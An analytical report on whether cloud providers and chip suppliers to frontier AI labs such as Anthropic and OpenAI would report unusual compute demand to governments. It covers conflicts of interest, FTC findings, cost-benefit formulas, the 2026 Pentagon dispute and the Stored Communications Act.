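Nvidia can learn things as a lender or guarantor that it would not learn by selling chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that before Nvidia helps finance a customer's data center, it looks "very deeply" at the customer, its plans and everything the site needs. When Nvidia finances a site, it can ask about the intended tenant and the schedule, but it still does not see what the tenant runs there.

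Cloud companies also earn fees by selling access to Claude, which many businesses buy through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Lichtenberg reports that such sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. The fees give cloud companies a second commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well, and the sales give them information about customer demand that a landlord or chip designer lacks. If Claude's sales on a cloud company's platform were flat while Anthropic was urgently asking for more chips, the company would have some reason to doubt that customer demand explained the order. The comparison would be imperfect, since Anthropic also sells directly and through the other clouds.

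### Rivals

The companies that earn the most from hosting the labs also compete with them for customers. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses that Anthropic wants to serve, Amazon has the Nova models, and Microsoft develops models including the Phi series. SpaceX rents data centers to Anthropic while developing its own model, Grok.

Owning part of a lab reduces this rivalry but does not end it. Suppose a customer leaves Anthropic for Google's Gemini, and the contract would earn either company $100 million in profit. Google gains $100 million but, as the owner of 13.4% of Anthropic, bears about $13 million of Anthropic's loss, so it ends up about $87 million better off. The real sums would differ because Google also earns fees and rent from Anthropic, but a minority shareholding gives it no general reason to stop competing.

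Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts were hard to foresee or reduce. It warned that the cloud companies might keep scarce computing power for their own models or give it to other labs they had invested in. They might also "gain insight" into Anthropic's operations and compute needs, and use it to shape their own strategies.

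Companies include such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings describe what could happen and are poor evidence that it has. The second danger is still plausible, because labs order so far ahead that a competitor who knew about the orders could plan its own purchases or its next model launch around them. A supplier that noticed a sudden surge could therefore use the information commercially, whether or not it told a government.

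Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, when it began investigating these partnerships. She told the news site Axios in November 2026 that the shareholdings created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The FTC's investigation gives better evidence than the prospectus because its staff read the companies' internal documents.

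### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

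To protect business secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain feature. Many of their findings may therefore describe just one of the three partnerships, and readers can't tell which. The staff also did not judge whether any company had broken the law.

They found that the investors had some influence over the labs, although it varied. At least one partnership allowed senior executives of the cloud company to advise the lab, and at least one required the lab to give advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. A company spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI. One person had also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

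At least one partnership contract required the lab to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as it sold directly, so the lab could not release a new model on its own first. A cloud company with that right will normally hear about a new model before the public does, but it might not hear about a model that the lab built only for its own research.

The staff found that information reached the investors in several ways. At least one cloud company saw its partner lab's weekly revenue and how many customers the lab had for direct access to its models. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. Another document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed years of future infrastructure needs, which would help the cloud company decide where to build data centers and what to put in them.

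Employees may have passed on the most revealing information. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to spend most of their time working in the other's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Some cloud companies also had access to details of a lab's most advanced models and how it developed them.

A supplier often can't tell from its meters and invoices whether a lab is using computing power for research or to serve customers. An engineer working inside the lab might know that AI agents had begun to run thousands of experiments, and an executive with advance notice of major decisions might know that the lab planned to move chips from its products to research. Through them, the supplier could learn the reason for a change that looked ordinary in its usage records.

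But the knowledge might not reach the people who handle the lab's orders. At least one cloud company said publicly that different teams had decided on its investment and negotiated the cloud contract. Internal documents suggested that several companies still saw the two as linked, and one company put a large cloud commitment first in a list of reasons for its partnership. This shows coordination when the companies made their deals, but it is weaker evidence that investment and data center teams would later compare what they knew about a lab's research.

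The documents also support Anthropic's concern about competition. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. A cloud company with such plans has a strong reason to want to know how fast the lab's research is moving.

FTC staff noted that a cloud company might depend on a lab less than its contracts suggest. According to one company's documents, if its partner ran out of money, the company could rent the partner's machines to other customers or use them itself. That was reassuring while chips were scarce, but it would be less so if demand for AI fell among all customers at once.

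### What has changed since the study

The FTC's information ends in September 2024, apart from some public reports, and the sums have since grown much larger. Its staff listed investments in Anthropic of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. Those minimums are now more than 27 times as large for Amazon and about 40 times as large for Google.

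Microsoft and OpenAI have also changed the terms of their partnership. When the FTC collected its evidence, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had a right to a share of its profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Under a new agreement signed in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27% and gave up the right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. The companies revised the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud company.

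OpenAI can therefore spread its demand across more suppliers than it could in 2024. Microsoft will probably see a smaller share of that demand, and companies such as Amazon a larger one. If OpenAI sharply increased its research, no single supplier would be as well placed to notice as Microsoft was under its exclusive contract.

Anthropic is now a public company and must publish its results every quarter, so its suppliers know less about its finances that others do not. Its published accounts do not show how it uses its chips from week to week. It is unclear whether Amazon or Google still has all the consultation and information rights that existed in 2024, because the FTC did not say which partnership had which rights and the newer contracts are heavily redacted.

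### Which supplier has which role

Suppliers differ widely in how they combine the three roles. The table covers the main hyperscalers, two chip designers, SpaceX and one neocloud, CoreWeave.

| Supplier | Owner | Seller | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic; $50 billion investment announced in OpenAI | At least $110.0 billion from Anthropic | Yes, with Nova |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic | Yes, with Gemini |
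| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025; shares in Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion from Anthropic; OpenAI is a larger customer | Yes, with its own models |
| Nvidia | $30 billion investment announced in OpenAI; shares in Anthropic | Chips, often through cloud companies | Slightly; it releases models but mainly sells chips |
| Broadcom | Small stake in Anthropic | Chips and leases to Anthropic, with up to $42 billion of loans | No |
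| SpaceX | No known stake | Up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic | Yes, with Grok |
| CoreWeave | No known stake | Up to $22.4 billion from OpenAI, under contracts signed by September 2025 | No |

Google has strong interests as Anthropic's part-owner, supplier and rival, and they conflict. A surge in Anthropic's research could raise the value of Google's stake in Anthropic and bring it more chip orders, but could also make Claude a stronger competitor to Gemini. SpaceX is also a rival but has no known stake in Anthropic, so it would gain from Anthropic's success mainly through the rent Anthropic pays it.

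Broadcom has no competing model and would gain little if Anthropic fell behind. As a lender, it mainly needs Anthropic to survive and repay its debts, so it has reason to watch for trouble as well as growth. It would worry about an order Anthropic could not afford, even if the order was unrelated to a change in research.

CoreWeave appears to have the simplest position, because it rents out chips and neither owns a significant part of a frontier lab nor competes with one. But it depends for those chips on Nvidia, which owns shares in CoreWeave and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

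## Whether reporting a customer would pay

For most suppliers, telling a government about a lab's unusual demand would risk money for no certain reward. The argument for expecting silence is that a report may lower the lab's value, lose the supplier the lab's business and lead to a lawsuit, while silence carries no penalty. All four premises are plausible, but what happened to Anthropic in 2026 casts doubt on some of them.

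### The argument for silence

A supplier that owns part of a lab loses money if its report leads a government to restrict the lab and investors then mark down the shares. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reports that Amazon gained $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. A fall in Anthropic's value could erase a gain of that size just as quickly.

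Anthropic's value kept rising, however, through two hostile acts by the US government. In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded its products. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this happened a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about a security flaw in one of the models. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) puts Anthropic's value just before the Pentagon's decision at $380 billion. By late May, Anthropic had announced a value of $965 billion, and its November share offering put it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (The Irish Times, 2026).

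The company might have been worth even more without these disputes, and neither measure limited its research. A strict limit on research could do much more damage. But if a report revealed that a lab's AI had begun to speed up its research, investors might also welcome the news, because many of them invested in the hope of that result.

The second premise is that the lab would take its business elsewhere if a supplier reported it. Reporting in secret would give the supplier little protection, since a lab with half a dozen suppliers can guess which one reported it. The report may also become public quickly. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) appeared in June, two days after Jassy's call.

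Leaving is difficult, though, because Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments. FTC staff warned that such partnerships can also create technical barriers to moving, and there are few alternatives. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two-thirds. Anthropic's $110.0 billion commitment to Amazon was still in its amended prospectus in November, five months after Jassy's warning.

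SpaceX has much less protection. Quartz (2026) reports that its first lease to Anthropic runs for 180 days, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on another from March. Once fully delivered, the two agreements would bring SpaceX about $37 billion a year.

A supplier could also lose the business without angering anyone. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, while its commitments to suppliers remain. If a government's response to a report drove those customers away, Anthropic might become unable to pay. Other companies that rent from the same supplier might also leave if they feared being reported next.

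The risk that a lab would sue a supplier for reporting it depends on what the supplier has promised to keep confidential. To win damages, the lab would have to prove that the report caused its losses, which could mean discussing its computing plans in court. It would also be suing a company that runs its machines. For these reasons, a quiet settlement seems more likely than a trial. Legal risk can still prevent a report, because a lawyer who cannot estimate the liability will usually advise the supplier to say nothing.

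The last premise, that a supplier loses nothing by staying silent, would fail if a lab's runaway research later caused serious harm. Congress would then want to know which companies had noticed the warning signs. The US Constitution bars lawmakers from making past conduct a crime, so a supplier that broke no law would mainly face lost government contracts, stricter regulation and claims from its shareholders. These consequences could come years later, after the executives who chose silence had left.

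### The comparison as a formula

Reporting pays, in expected money, when

pF + G + A > qM + sD + K

The left side adds up the benefits of reporting, and the right side adds up the costs.

- p is the chance that someone finds out about the silence, and F is the penalty if they do. F includes lost contracts and damage to the supplier's reputation as well as fines.
- G is the value of the government's goodwill.
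- A is the supplier's gain from slowing a rival.
- q is the chance that reporting loses the customer, and M is the profit margin lost with it.
- s is the share of the lab that the supplier owns, and D is the fall in the lab's value.
- K is the expected cost of legal liability.

Suppose a cloud company owns 5% of a lab and expects a report to lower the lab's value by $85 billion, which is less than 6% of Anthropic's value at its share offering. As a shareholder, the company would lose 5% of the $85 billion, or $4.25 billion.

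It also sees a 20% chance of losing the lab as a customer, which would cost it $33 billion in profit, assuming a 30% margin on a contract as large as Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. This adds an expected loss of $6.6 billion and brings the total cost of reporting to $10.85 billion plus K.

Suppose that G, A and K are all zero and there is a 20% chance that someone finds out that the company stayed silent. Reporting would then pay only if the penalty were above $54.25 billion ($10.85 billion divided by 20%), which is more than Amazon has promised to invest in OpenAI.

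The penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of discovery. If that chance were 80%, a penalty of about $13.6 billion would be enough. If the chance of discovery were unchanged but long-term contract commitments reduced the chance of losing the customer from 20% to 5%, reporting would cost $5.9 billion and the necessary penalty would fall to $29.5 billion.

Goodwill that a supplier can count on receiving is a stronger incentive than a penalty of the same size. In this example, the supplier would expect to escape the penalty four times out of five, so a government contract that brought in $10.85 billion of profit would have the same effect as a $54.25 billion penalty.

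The formula counts only money. An executive who feared a disaster might report at a loss, and one who thought the government would misuse the information might stay silent even if reporting paid. The formula also assumes that the supplier can estimate D, which depends mostly on what the government does next. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Ben Murphy, who feared that the June export controls would discourage labs from being open with the government. Suppliers could be discouraged too, since every harsh response to a report raises the loss that the next supplier expects.

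### How the answer changes with the supplier

The table compares the original company with three other invented suppliers, again setting goodwill and legal liability at zero.

| Supplier | Cost of reporting | Gain from slowing a rival | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with a 5% stake | $10.85 billion | None | 20% | $54.25 billion |
| Same company with a rival lab | $10.85 billion | $8 billion | 20% | $14.25 billion |
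| Neocloud with one large customer | $6 billion | None | 20% | $30 billion |
| Chip designer with no frontier model | $2.5 billion | None | 5% | $50 billion |

Owning a rival lab changes the result for a supplier more than anything else in the table. The $8 billion gain assumes that the supplier's own AI business captures a little over 9% of the value the customer loses. If the gain were above $10.85 billion, the supplier would profit from reporting even with no penalty for silence.

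Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it would bear 13.4% of any loss in Anthropic's value caused by a report. Ignoring lost rent and fees, Google would gain from reporting Anthropic if its own AI business gained more than 13.4% of the value Anthropic lost.

A supplier that owns shares in several labs may be more willing to report the labs in which it owns less. Siegler estimated in March 2026 that Microsoft owned about 23% of OpenAI and 1.3% of Anthropic. Suppose that reporting either lab lowered its value by $85 billion and raised the other's by $17 billion. Microsoft would lose about $1.1 billion on its Anthropic stake and gain $3.9 billion on its OpenAI stake if it reported Anthropic, but would lose about $19.6 billion and gain only $0.2 billion if it reported OpenAI. Microsoft has since bought more Anthropic shares, but its stake in OpenAI is still far larger. A government that relied on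 voluntary reports might therefore receive the fewest reports about a lab from the companies that know the most about it.

The neocloud owns no part of the lab, but it depends on the lab's business. The table uses a 50% chance that reporting would lose it $12 billion in profit, for an expected cost of $6 billion. At a 20% chance of discovery, a $30 billion penalty for staying silent would match that cost. But if the whole company is worth only $25 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, so the expected penalty is at most $5 billion. The government would have to raise the chance of discovery above 24%, for example through inspections, before any fine could make reporting the less costly choice.

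The chip designer has the least to lose by reporting. If it owns 1% of the lab and has a 5% chance of losing the customer, with the same $33 billion at stake, reporting has an expected cost of $2.5 billion. But the threat of a penalty for staying silent would have little effect, because the designer knows little about how the lab uses the chips and nobody is likely to prove later that it noticed the unusual demand. Government goodwill may matter more, because a chip designer needs export licences to sell its best products in some countries. A favourable licensing decision that added $3 billion in profit would outweigh the cost of reporting.

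These figures apply to a chip designer that can easily find other buyers. Broadcom, however, has leases to Anthropic that reach $161.2 billion, and it lends Anthropic money for the rent. If a report left Anthropic unable to pay, Broadcom could lose much more than the profit on future sales.

### Why a supplier might speak anyway

Under the formula, a supplier might report a lab out of rivalry, to win the government's favour or for fear of blame. Rivalry is the most obvious reason, because a report might delay a competitor's next model without any work by the supplier's engineers. The report could also look public-spirited, which would help the supplier defend itself if the lab complained.

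But a government might also restrict labs other than the one a supplier reports. Nolan, citing Axios, writes that after the June export controls, an administration official said any future model as capable as Anthropic's would have to go through the government before release. A cloud company that reported a customer's accelerating research could similarly bring new rules on its own lab. It would gain from the delay only if the rules hurt the customer more than they hurt the company, so A could even be negative for a supplier whose own lab was close behind.

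Government business gives a supplier a different reason to report a customer. The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban* reports that Amazon provides cloud and AI services to more than 11,000 US government agencies. A company with so many government customers has reason to stay on good terms with officials, and its staff already talk to them regularly, so it could easily find someone to tell.

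The supplier's gain from reporting is harder to predict. Officials cannot properly promise a contract in exchange for a tip, and the agency that receives the warning may have no say over the supplier's contracts or licences. If the government changed, the supplier could also lose the officials' goodwill and still have an angry customer. Goodwill probably matters most when the supplier is already waiting for a decision from the same officials.

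Fear of later blame gives suppliers some reason to report a lab, because the invoices, power readings and repair requests that might reveal its unusual demand would also help an investigator show what the supplier could have noticed. The FTC has already required cloud companies to hand over internal documents about their partnerships. If a company had reported nothing, an email in which an engineer asked why a customer had suddenly moved its machines to research would be very awkward.

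A supplier can also protect itself by not looking for unusual demand. If the penalty depends on having noticed the demand, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to analyse its customers' use. Fear of blame encourages reporting only if suppliers expect to be held responsible for demand they should have noticed, as well as demand they did notice.

### The Pentagon turns on Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested how much suppliers would do to please the government when it acted against their customer. The dispute began over Anthropic's terms of use, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

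Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Herrera and Nolan report that the government had never applied this label to a US business, and that the administration also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

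It was unclear at first how widely the designation would apply. Investors and customers feared that Anthropic might lose all business with companies that worked for the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. That would have seriously threatened Anthropic, because its largest suppliers also sell to the military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the restriction covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts, Fortune (2026) reported.

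The big cloud companies chose the narrow reading within days. A Microsoft spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by KQ2, that the company's lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could remain available to every customer except the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon. Google and Amazon took the same position, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba, 2026) reports that by 10 March Amazon was helping customers move their Pentagon work to other models on its cloud.

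The companies therefore did what the order required and kept selling Claude to everyone else. If they had valued the government's goodwill more, they might have dropped Claude altogether or announced a review of their ties with Anthropic. Amazon did neither, despite having thousands of government customers.

A federal judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Google and Microsoft still bought more Anthropic shares in November.

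This is good evidence that government hostility alone will not make suppliers abandon a valuable customer. It is weaker evidence about whether they would report one. The narrow reading let the companies keep both the Pentagon and Anthropic as customers, so they never had to choose. The dispute was also public from the start, and the suppliers had no secret information that the government wanted.

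Amazon had stood by Claude in March, but in June it took damaging news about Claude to the Treasury Secretary. It may have been responding to a request. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's researchers had found the flaw by testing a product already on sale, so reporting it involved less legal risk than revealing how a customer used Amazon's machines.

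Politics can also affect how much a supplier gains from reporting. Officials might welcome a warning about a lab they already distrust more than one about a lab they favour, but the supplier should also expect them to respond more harshly and the distrusted lab's value to fall further. A supplier with a small stake in the lab might accept that loss in return for officials' goodwill. The decision to report could then depend more on the lab's standing in Washington than on how unusual its demand was.

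### Copying the lab

A supplier that develops its own models can also profit by treating a customer's unusual demand as evidence that a new method works and trying to replicate it. Ramzanali argues that large cloud companies have an incentive to watch their customers' businesses because they sell so many products themselves.

Copying gives silence a value that the original formula leaves out. Call it C, the profit that a supplier expects from acting on the signal while few others know about it. Reporting then pays only if

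pF + G + A > qM + sD + K + C

If copying were worth $5 billion to the first hypothetical cloud company, reporting would cost it $15.85 billion. The penalty needed at a 20% chance of discovery would then rise from $54.25 billion to $79.25 billion.

C depends on how much the supplier knows. A supplier could not learn the lab's method from usage records alone, so C is likely largest for partners with engineers inside the lab.

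A supplier could also spend six months trying to copy the lab and report it only after failing. By then it would have less to gain from silence and more to gain from slowing its rival, but the government would get the warning half a year late. If the supplier caught up instead, two labs would be speeding up their research, and the company best placed to warn the government would own one of them.

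A supplier may be able to slow a lab without a government's help. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes posts in which Elon Musk said that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. The formal announcement contained no such clause, according to Fortune (2026), so the legal force of Musk's statement is uncertain. But after the first 180 days, SpaceX can end the lease with 90 days' notice anyway. It would lose the rent, but it could slow a competitor without having to justify the decision to an official.

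### Waiting for another supplier

When several suppliers notice the same thing, each may hope that another will report it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if one person acts, but only that person bears the burden of acting.

Suppose several suppliers have their own AI labs, and each would gain $20 billion if the government slowed a customer they share. Reporting the customer costs $10 billion, but only to the supplier that does it. If there were only one such supplier, it would report and come out $10 billion ahead. If there were two, each would prefer the other to report, because the one that didn't report would gain the full $20 billion.

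Suppose neither supplier knows what the other will do. A supplier that reports gets $10 billion whatever the other does. One that stays silent gets $20 billion if the other reports and nothing otherwise, so the two choices are equally good on average when the other has a 50% chance of reporting. If each reports with that probability, there is a 25% chance that neither does. With four suppliers, the same reasoning gives each a 79% chance of staying silent, and the chance that nobody reports rises to about 40%.

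The calculation assumes that the suppliers are identical and see the same evidence. In practice, their stakes are very different, and a supplier that has a rival lab and owns no shares in the customer may not want to wait. Each supplier also sees only part of the lab's activity, so it might stay silent because it assumes the others know more.

Staying silent is also riskier for a supplier when the lab has several, because if one reports the lab, investigators will ask the others what they knew. Suppose the lab has three suppliers besides the first invented cloud company, and each has a 10% chance of reporting. If any report would expose the company's silence, the chance of that silence being discovered rises from 20% to about 42%, and the penalty needed to make reporting pay falls from $54.25 billion to about $26 billion.

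A government could strengthen this effect by rewarding only the first supplier to come forward, which would give suppliers a reason to hurry. US competition authorities do this when they offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

Companies don't always wait for one another before raising concerns. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* carries a Reuters report that Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns in June. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the number of other companies at five. But all of them could examine a model that was on sale, whereas only one or two suppliers might see a change in a lab's computing.

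### People inside the supplier

The formula treats a supplier as one decision-maker, but its employees have different interests from each other and from the shareholders. A salesperson who earns commission on a large order has a reason not to question it. A compliance officer gets no commission and may take the blame if the company misses something serious.

An engineer has even less reason to care about the company's losses. Suppose she owns $500,000 of shares in a supplier worth $2 trillion. If a report costs the company $10.85 billion and its market value falls by that amount, she loses about $2,700. She might accept that loss if she thought the lab's research was dangerous. She would worry much more about losing her job or being sued for revealing confidential information, so legal protection could influence her more than a large fine on her employer would.

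She may also know only that some machines are now being used for different work, and not have seen the contract or the lab's explanation. A government that received her warning would have to ask the supplier for those details.

Colleagues may disapprove of an employee who speaks up about a customer. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some staff joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use the new model. In that case the chief executive had spoken up, and an ordinary employee would have much less protection.

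Senior executives can commit the whole company in a single conversation. Jassy mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether he expected export controls to follow. An executive who doesn't foresee how strongly a government will react may pass on a warning that the company's lawyers and accountants would have advised against.

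## What confidentiality a supplier owes its customer

Jassy's warning about Claude concerned a product already on sale. But an executive would learn that Anthropic was moving hundreds of thousands of chips from its products to research only because Anthropic was a customer. Contracts, a 1986 privacy law, trade secret law and securities law limit what a supplier may do with such information. The big cloud companies, which can see the most, face the tightest limits.

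### What the contracts promise

Standard cloud contracts protect a customer's content more firmly than records of how the customer uses the service. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promises in its customer agreement not to "disclose Your Content to any government or third party" except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. Content means what the customer puts on the machines, such as code, training data and models.

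The number of chips a customer rents is usage data rather than content. A 2017 version of the agreement, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, let AWS process usage data, which it called "Service Attributes", for billing. AWS could use account information, a third category, under its general privacy policy. The promise about governments applied only to content. AWS also agreed to notify the customer of any legal demand for that content, unless the law forbade it.

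The standard AWS terms protect Amazon's secrets more than the customer's business plans. An archived set of service terms required customers with no other confidentiality agreement not to disclose AWS's confidential information. Microsoft's and Google's standard terms are broader and bind both sides. They cover non-public information that a reasonable person would recognise as confidential, which could include an order for 100,000 chips, and they allow disclosure when the law requires it.

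All three companies can keep their promises about content fairly easily. Each offers encryption and confidential computing that can prevent its own staff from seeing that content, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal study of government access to cloud data.

A lab that spends billions of dollars a year does not rely on standard terms. Any confidentiality clauses in Anthropic's cloud contracts are not public, but its $110 billion contract with Amazon almost certainly has one that protects both sides. This is all the more likely because Anthropic has told investors it worries about what its suppliers learn. A careful lawyer at Amazon would assume that the clause covers orders, forecasts and usage data.

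Such clauses nearly always allow disclosures that the law requires. A supplier could therefore disclose a customer's information in response to a subpoena or under a reporting law, but the exception would not cover volunteering it to officials. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise to hide a crime, but that is little help to a supplier whose customer has lawfully sped up its research.

### Whether a report could free the lab from its contract

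Anthropic can cancel its commitment to Amazon only if Amazon commits an uncured material breach, according to Sean. This is a failure that deprives Anthropic of much of what it bargained for and that Amazon does not fix in the time allowed. If Amazon wrongly told a government about Anthropic's use of its machines, Anthropic could argue that the disclosure was such a breach.

Anthropic's best argument would be that Amazon could repair a broken cluster within 30 days but could not undo a disclosure to officials. Anthropic could add that it needs to trust a supplier that is also a competitor, and that it would never have shared its forecasts without a promise of secrecy.

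Amazon would reply that Anthropic was still getting the computing power it had bought. American courts usually consider how much of the expected benefit the injured side has lost, whether money could make up for it, how much the other side would forfeit, and whether that side acted in good faith. Most of these factors favour Amazon. The chips would still be running, Amazon would forfeit most of a $110 billion contract, and a warning given out of concern for public safety would look like good faith. Amazon could also offer a partial cure by disciplining staff, tightening its procedures and asking the agency to keep the information secret. Anthropic's case would be stronger if Amazon had leaked the information to slow down a rival, or if the contract listed any breach of confidentiality as grounds for cancellation.

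A court would therefore probably leave the contract in place after a single report, though Anthropic might win damages. Even a weak claim could be valuable to a lab that wanted to end its contract. Suppose Anthropic had paid Amazon at an even rate for two years and owed another $88 billion. If the market price of computing had fallen by a quarter, Anthropic could rent the same capacity elsewhere for $66 billion and save $22 billion. A 10% chance of persuading a court to end the contract would be worth $2.2 billion, and Anthropic could use the claim to bargain for a lower price. If chips were scarce, Anthropic would want to keep the contract and the claim would be worth much less.

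This weakens one reason to think that a supplier with a long contract can report its customer without losing too much money. In the invented example of the cloud company with a 5% stake, long-term commitments almost halved the cost of reporting. If reporting might end those commitments, the supplier can't count on all of that saving.

### The bar on volunteering records to a government

Even if the contract said nothing about confidentiality, a cloud company in the United States would have to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The relevant section is 18 U.S.C. § 2702, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. Whether it forbids a particular report depends on who the supplier is, what it would disclose and to whom.

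The rules apply to companies that serve the public, either with a communication service such as email or with a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code defines as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" by electronic means. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) gives cloud computing providers as an example. A service that charges a fee can still count as serving the public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual*, a guide for prosecutors from about 2009, compares such services to a movie theater, which is open to the public because anyone can buy a ticket.

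The Act protects the contents of communications most strongly. The Justice Department's manual describes contents as the actual files in a customer's account, so a lab's code, data and models would normally qualify. A provider that serves the public may not give these to anyone, including the government, unless an exception applies.

Other information about the customer counts as a record. The manual calls this a catch-all category and includes logs of account usage among its examples. Invoices, chip-hours, pending orders and power readings for a lab's cluster seem to be records. An engineer's conclusion that the lab has begun a large training run probably is too, if she drew it from the power readings without opening any files.

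A public provider may not knowingly give a government agency "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber to or customer" of its service. Because the ban covers "other information" as well as records, a provider that told an official about a customer's surge in demand, without handing over any documents, would still be revealing information about a customer.

A customer can sue a provider that breaks this rule and recover its own losses and any profit the provider made from the violation. A court can add punitive damages if the violation was deliberate. The lab would still have to show the losses the report caused, but its claim would not depend on what the two companies agreed to keep secret, as a claim for breach of contract would.

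### When the Act lets a cloud company speak

The simplest exception is consent. A lab could agree in its contract that a supplier may notify a named agency if, for example, the share of the lab's chips doing research rises above a stated level. This would answer most objections under contract and trade secret law, because the lab would have authorised the disclosure. The clause would need to be precise. Lu, writing about constitutional limits on searches, argues that accepting terms of service counts as voluntary consent only if the terms are specific and clear enough. Labs have little commercial reason to offer such a clause, but a lab that wanted outsiders to believe its safety promises might do so.

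A provider may also give records to an agency in an emergency, if it believes in good faith that someone is at risk of death or serious injury and that the agency needs the information at once. For example, a cloud company could hand over the relevant records if a lab's AI agents were shutting down a hospital's computers. A steep rise in research computing fits this exception much less well, because any danger is uncertain and may be months away. But the test depends on what the provider honestly believes, so an executive who feared a catastrophe within days could argue that the exception applied. The company would find it hard to claim urgency if it had spent weeks discussing the matter with its lawyers.

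Another exception covers disclosures that are "necessarily incident" to running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. This would help a cloud company whose customer was attacking its network or using machines without paying. A supplier that owned shares in the lab might argue that the shares were property that needed protection, but reporting the lab to the government would be more likely to lower their value than to protect it.

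A provider may give the police the contents of a communication if it came across them by accident and they appear to relate to a crime, but there is no equivalent exception for records. A technician who happened to see a message describing a crime could therefore find it easier to report than one who inferred the same crime from electricity use.

A supplier could try to warn the government without naming anyone. The Congressional Research Service reports the Justice Department's view that the ban does not cover aggregate data, as long as the data reveals nothing about a particular customer. A cloud company could then tell officials that its AI customers' total use had risen by 20% in a month. This works well if the company has hundreds of similar customers. But if half of a company's two million chips went to one lab and the total suddenly rose by 400,000, officials could easily guess which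 lab was responsible, and the lab could argue that the company had identified it.

These exceptions suit crises and attacks much better than a gradual change in how a lab does research. A public cloud company that noticed such a change would usually need the lab's consent or a legal demand from the government before reporting it. But an agency that doesn't know about the change may never make that demand.

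### Easier to tell a newspaper than an agency

The Act does, however, let a public provider give a customer's usage records "to any person other than a governmental entity". It would allow Amazon to send records of Anthropic's chip-hours to a newspaper or a rival lab, but not to the Department of Commerce. Contracts and trade secret law would usually prevent disclosure to private parties, but if a lab had not protected its usage data by contract, the Act would keep the data only from the government.

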